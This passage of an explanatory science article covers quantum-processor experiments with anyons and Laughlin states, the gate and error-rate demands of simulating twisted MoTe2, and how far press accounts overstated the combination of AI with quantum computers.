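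In 2024, some of the same researchers made anyons based on the symmetries of a square, but those cannot perform every operation. Anyons based on the symmetries of a triangle differ in that two of one type can fuse into a single anyon of the same type. Lo and colleagues demonstrated this by moving a pair around the torus and leaving a single anyon behind.

They stored information in pairs of anyons called fluxes. Each pair has three states, which a local measurement on one flux cannot tell apart, so it acts as a qutrit, the three-level counterpart of a qubit. Moving one flux of the first pair around both fluxes of the second performs an entangling gate:

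|a, b⟩ → |a, −a − b⟩ (modulo 3)

For example, if a is 1 and b is 0, b becomes 2. The team started with the first qutrit in an equal superposition of its three values, so the gate should have linked the values of the two qutrits perfectly. The measured correlation was 0.86 ± 0.03, where 1 is perfect and 1/3 is the value before the gate.

The other two operations are measurements. The first braids an extra pair of fluxes around part of the stored pair and then fuses the extra pair, which should leave nothing behind if the stored pair has no overall charge. The test for an empty site gave 0.84 ± 0.04 in that case and 0.06 ± 0.03 for a charged pair, compared with ideal values of 1 and 0. The second compares a stored pair with a reference pair by carrying a charge around one flux from each.

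These three operations are enough to build any quantum operation. Lo's team demonstrated each one separately and combined them to prepare a magic state, a special input that ordinary error-corrected machines need for some gates and use many qubits to produce. The team did not run a complete algorithm.

The experiment also did not correct errors. "So far, we've ignored the question of error correction," co-author Ruben Verresen told Williams. The protection that anyons offer grows with the distance between them, and on a 3×3 torus no two sites are more than two steps apart. A larger grid would help only if the machine also found and corrected errors as they occurred.

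A Laughlin state on a processor also needs error correction. In a cold material, the energy gap makes stray anyons rare. Once a circuit has prepared the state on IonQ's machine, no such gap protects it, and noise damages it like any other state of the qubits. A machine can keep checking all the conditions that define the S3 state without disturbing the stored information, because those conditions are compatible with one another. The terms of the Laughlin Hamiltonian are not all compatible, so measuring one can disturb another. There is therefore little reason to use the one-third Laughlin state for computing with anyons on a processor.

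## What joining AI and quantum computers would take

Neither of the two June studies used data from the other, and Fan's force field was not used to design Shen's circuit. Cao has proposed two ways to combine the tools, but some public accounts described them as already combined.

### Public claims and what the papers contain

The Spanish science news agency SINC made the strongest claim, saying in the summary at the top of *La IA y la computación cuántica aceleran el diseño de nuevos materiales* that the Washington team had shown that combining AI with quantum computers makes it possible to simulate complex systems. Neither paper shows this. The agency's picture caption is more accurate because it attributes the simulated stacks to AI alone. The University of Washington's announcement describes the two studies separately and presents a hybrid tool as a hope for the future.

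The university's description, "dozens of sheets of atoms", fits the ten-sheet stacks in the preprint by Fan and colleagues only if every plane of atoms counts as a sheet. The journal version may include thicker stacks, so the preprint does not disprove the claim. In a 2026 conference abstract, Fan and colleagues describe a division between layers that continues "deep into the bulk", but do not say how many sheets.

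In the preprint, the new electronic behaviour comes from calculations on four sheets, although a caption in the announcement attributes new quantum phenomena to "huge stacks".

The announcement describes "a self-improving design loop", in which quantum computers discover materials for future quantum computers. A quantum computer would have to identify a promising material, someone would have to make it and build better qubits from it, and the improved computer would then have to run the next search. Shen's experiment completes none of these steps, although its method might one day help with the search. The experiment itself also had no feedback, because the team fixed the circuit's settings before using the hardware.

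Neither team discovered a new material. MoTe2 is a known compound, and another team has already made and measured a 2+2 stack, so Fan contributed predictions about how such stacks behave. Shen's team prepared a state that Laughlin described in 1983.

Other AI models do propose new compounds. According to MIT (2025), generative models from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta have helped researchers design tens of millions of materials, but they do poorly at designing materials with exotic quantum properties. Researchers had identified only about a dozen candidate quantum spin liquids, magnetic materials that might be useful for quantum computing, after a decade of research.

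### From twisted MoTe2 to a measured phase

Two-sheet MoTe2 at ν = −2/3 would be a good test of a joint method, because experimenters have already measured its Hall resistance. The calculation would start from the atoms' positions and predict that resistance.

The early steps already work. At a 3.89° twist, a force field can relax the 1,302 atoms in each moiré cell. Zhang and colleagues, from the same Washington group, then obtained all the parameters of a continuum model from DFT at this one angle and from data on single sheets. For other angles, they combine the model with atomic positions relaxed by a machine-learning force field, without further DFT. The model includes the electric potentials that arise when relaxation strains the sheets or shifts charge between them.

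The next step adds the repulsion between holes. If the calculation keeps only the top band, the Hamiltonian has the form

H = Σ E(k) nₖ + Σ V(k₁, k₂, q) c†(k₁+q) c†(k₂−q) c(k₂) c(k₁)

Here nₖ is 1 if a hole has momentum k and 0 otherwise, and E(k) is the energy of that hole in the band. In the second sum, each c removes a hole and each c† adds one, so two holes exchange momentum q while their total momentum stays the same. The strength V depends on the band's wavefunctions, which the continuum model supplies. It also depends on how much the surrounding insulators and electrodes weaken the repulsion, which theorists have to estimate separately. Other groups have used ordinary computers to construct this Hamiltonian for small clusters, for exact diagonalization.

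The main thing missing is a circuit for this Hamiltonian. The Hamiltonian in the preprint by Shen and colleagues describes no particular material. Once lengths are in units of the magnetic length, its only adjustable number is the circumference of the cylinder. The preprint calls the Laughlin state a "material-intrinsic" kind of order, meaning that it arises from the repulsion between electrons.

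A direct translation of the MoTe2 Hamiltonian would need far more gates. In a cluster of 27 moiré cells, each total momentum has 13 possible pairs of holes. The repulsion can turn any of these pairs into any other, which gives 78 hops for each of 27 momenta, or 2,106 in all. The table assumes that a pair hop takes 17 two-qubit gates and a pair that stays in place takes two, as in Shen's circuit, and that the circuit makes a single pass through all the terms.

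| | Laughlin circuit | MoTe2, 9 cells | MoTe2, 27 cells | MoTe2, 27 cells, two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 6 electrons | 6 holes | 18 holes | 18 holes |
| Qubits | 16 | 9 | 27 | 54 |
| Possible arrangements | 8,008 | 84 | 4.7 million | about 100 trillion |
| Pair hops | 17 | 54 | 2,106 | about 37,000 |
| Two-qubit gates | 369 | about 1,000 | about 36,500 | about 635,000 |
| Gate error rate at which one run in ten has no error | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.006% | 0.0004% |

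IonQ's Forte-1 has an average error rate of about 0.3% per two-qubit gate, which is nearly low enough for the nine-cell cluster, but a laptop can solve that case instantly. The two-band cluster is too large for ordinary exact diagonalization, but its circuit would need gates nearly a thousand times as reliable as Forte-1's. Even with such gates, a quantum computer would have to compete with neural-network wavefunctions.

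Speed is another problem. If the 36,500 gates for the one-band cluster ran one after another at 950 microseconds each, a single run would take 35 seconds. If the measured energy varied by 30 meV from run to run, reducing the uncertainty to 0.3 meV, half the smallest reported gap of the −2/3 state, would take 10,000 runs, or four days. The team would need a new estimate each time it adjusted the circuit.

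A better choice of terms could cut these numbers sharply. Shen's circuit uses only 17 of the 252 pair hops in the full Hamiltonian for 16 orbitals. Dutkiewicz and colleagues made a similar reduction for their bosonic state. Particles can hop to distant sites in the idealized lattice model they targeted, but their circuit uses only operations on single sites and nearest neighbours. They could tune the circuit this way because they had already calculated the target state.

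Compact orbitals, each confined to one spot in the moiré cell, would keep most hops short, but they cannot be built from a single band with a nonzero Chern number. A team would have to add bands until the Chern numbers summed to zero, and each extra band adds one qubit per cell. The orbitals would also form a two-dimensional grid, while the Jordan-Wigner transform puts them in a single row. On a six-by-six grid numbered row by row, two vertical neighbours have five other qubits between them, and simulating a hop between them means tracking the minus signs from all five. *Probing topological matter and fermion dynamics on a neutral-atom quantum computer* (2025) describes a digital processor, built from atoms that can be rearranged, that simulates two-dimensional fermions and may suit such problems better.

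The physicist Xiao-Liang Qi proposed an alternative in 2011. In a band with a Chern number of 1, the electron waves can form rings around a cylinder, much like the orbitals of a Landau level. These rings would form a single chain like the one in Shen's experiment. At ν = −2/3, electrons fill a third of the band, so the circuit could start from the same 1001001… pattern.

However, Shen's circuit would lose some of its advantages on such a chain. With four moiré cells around the cylinder, the interaction would repeat every four orbitals instead of being the same at each one, so the circuit could need 20 angles instead of five. The sum of the particles' positions could also change by multiples of four, so about a quarter of random results with the right number of particles would pass the position check, compared with about 4% in Shen's experiment.

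The last step is to identify the state. Density and correlations alone would not be enough to distinguish the fractional liquid from the electron crystals that compete with it in MoTe2. A more direct test would be to simulate slowly threading one quantum of magnetic flux through the cylinder and count the charge that moves from one end to the other. The fractional state at −2/3 should move two-thirds of a charge, while an electron crystal with a Chern number of 1, like the one Liu's team inferred in a three-sheet device, should move a whole charge. Researchers could then compare the result with the measured Hall resistance, but simulating the slow change in flux would require many more gates.

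Even an error-free quantum computer would not correct mistakes in the earlier steps. If DFT put the wrong band on top, the circuit would give an accurate answer for a model that does not match the real material.

### AI as a guide for quantum simulations

Cao's first proposal is to "use AI to guide quantum simulations". The announcement doesn't explain how, but a model could help at several points in the MoTe2 calculation. Given the Hamiltonian, it could return a list of terms to keep, an order for the layers, or starting values for the angles. The quantum computer would then send measured energies back to the model for the next round.

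With only five angles, the Laughlin circuit was too simple to need this. But larger systems need more repetitions of the layers, and if each repetition has its own five angles, ten repetitions have 50 angles. Dutkiewicz's team adjusted 328 settings for only four particles.

An AI model could be trained on small clusters, for which ordinary computers can find the best angles at many twists and repulsion strengths. It would then predict angles for clusters too large to simulate. This is a fairly safe use of AI. A poor guess wastes time on the quantum computer but doesn't by itself make the final answer wrong, because the team can still measure the energy and keep searching. Noise is a harder problem. It distorts the measured energy, so the search may settle on angles fitted to the machine's errors instead of the material.

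AI could also help earlier, by choosing which stacks to simulate. The university says Cao's team plans to expand its datasets and develop models for a much wider range of materials. In *Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Twisted Moiré Materials*, Huang and Fan describe a step in this direction, a pretrained force field that needs little extra data for each material. They want to use it to compare how atoms shift across twist angles, numbers of layers and combinations of materials. A force field predicts only where the atoms go, so the team would also need a fast way to calculate bands before it could use these comparisons to shortlist stacks for a quantum computer.

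### Quantum computers as a source of training data

In the second proposal, quantum computers would "generate new data and insights that improve AI models". Each example in the data would pair a structure or Hamiltonian with a measured energy, density or set of correlations. To justify using a quantum computer, these results would have to be more accurate than those ordinary computers can produce.

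The Laughlin measurements do not meet that standard, because exact diagonalization gives the same quantities without noise. Expósito's six-qubit experiment gives an idea of current accuracy for energies, with estimates for the three ground states off by 8% to 28% of the energy gap even after error mitigation. A model trained on such data would learn the machine's errors along with the physics.

Quantum computers are far from being able to replace the DFT data behind Fan's force field. The training cell has 273 units of MoTe2. Even a very basic description, with 14 orbitals per unit and two spin states per orbital, would take 7,644 qubits. The largest processor in the Laughlin-state experiments has 156. The force field was also trained on nearly 11 million force components, and a quantum computer would have to estimate each one from repeated measurements.

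A quantum computer could more realistically supply a few very accurate reference values. For example, two DFT programs differ by about 20 meV on the relative heights of Γ and K, which determine where the first holes go in thick stacks. A reliable value for a small untwisted stack could show which program to trust, and researchers could use it to correct a model trained on DFT. In the group's follow-up study, eight new examples halved a pretrained model's force error, so a small dataset can be useful. The quantum result would also have to improve on methods for ordinary computers that are more accurate than standard DFT, such as quantum Monte Carlo.

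Neural-network wavefunctions could make better use of noisy data. A team could first train a network to reproduce the particle arrangements that a quantum computer measured, then continue training in the usual way, by lowering the energy. Physicists have already tried this with snapshots from arrays of neutral atoms. Because the measurements would only give the network a good starting point, the later training could remove many of the errors they introduced. The network would still have to learn the phases of the wavefunction from the energy or from measurements along other axes.

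In their Amazon post, Shen and colleagues suggest their three tests, of density, correlations and entanglement, as a benchmark for systems with no exact result for comparison. These tests could detect a state of the wrong type, but not an energy error of a few millielectronvolts, which is enough to spoil training data for twisted MoTe2.

### Hybrid projects elsewhere

Two US projects in the second half of 2026 also linked AI with quantum computing. Both are part of the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which aims to bring together AI, supercomputers, quantum computers and the department's scientific instruments.

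In July, IBM (2026) announced that a team from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Cleveland Clinic and IBM had used a quantum computer to calculate nine molecular configurations of a molten salt called FLiBe. The salt contains fluorine, lithium and beryllium, and fusion reactors could use it to produce tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that most designs need as fuel. The team divided the work between quantum and conventional computers. In IBM's best-known method of this kind, the quantum computer samples likely arrangements of the electrons, and a conventional computer solves the problem using only those arrangements. The method is fairly tolerant of noise because a faulty sample mostly just adds an unhelpful arrangement to the list.

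AI's role is less clear. Tom Beck of Oak Ridge described quantum computers as "enhanced by AI and exascale computing", but he was talking about the general search for better reactor materials. IBM attributes the nine calculations to the combination of quantum and conventional computing.

News coverage again went further than the announcement. The team calculated properties of a salt that might help to produce tritium, but did not make any tritium. *Quantum computing wielded to create extremely rare material critical to nuclear fusion* (Greene, 2026) suggests in its headline that the team did, and its summary describes a combination of supercomputing, AI and quantum computing.

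AI has a more specific job in a Harvard-led project that Sweet (2026) described in November in *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI*. The physicist Mikhail Lukin leads the project, and the partners include MIT, Cornell, three national laboratories, the quantum computing company QuEra, NVIDIA and Anthropic. The project's $12 million award is one of 12 that the Department of Energy announced on 9 October.

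The project is about quantum error correction, which spreads the information in one reliable qubit over many unreliable ones. The machine repeatedly checks the qubits for signs of error, and a program called a decoder works out what probably went wrong. Lukin's team plans to train AI models to learn which errors matter most for a given scientific problem, use AI to design codes and decoders for that problem, and test them on hardware at Harvard, MIT and QuEra.

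This kind of AI guidance works at a lower level than choosing a circuit, and it addresses the largest obstacle in the MoTe2 example, unreliable gates. A code designed for such a simulation could focus on protecting against the errors that conservation checks miss, such as a hop of the wrong strength.
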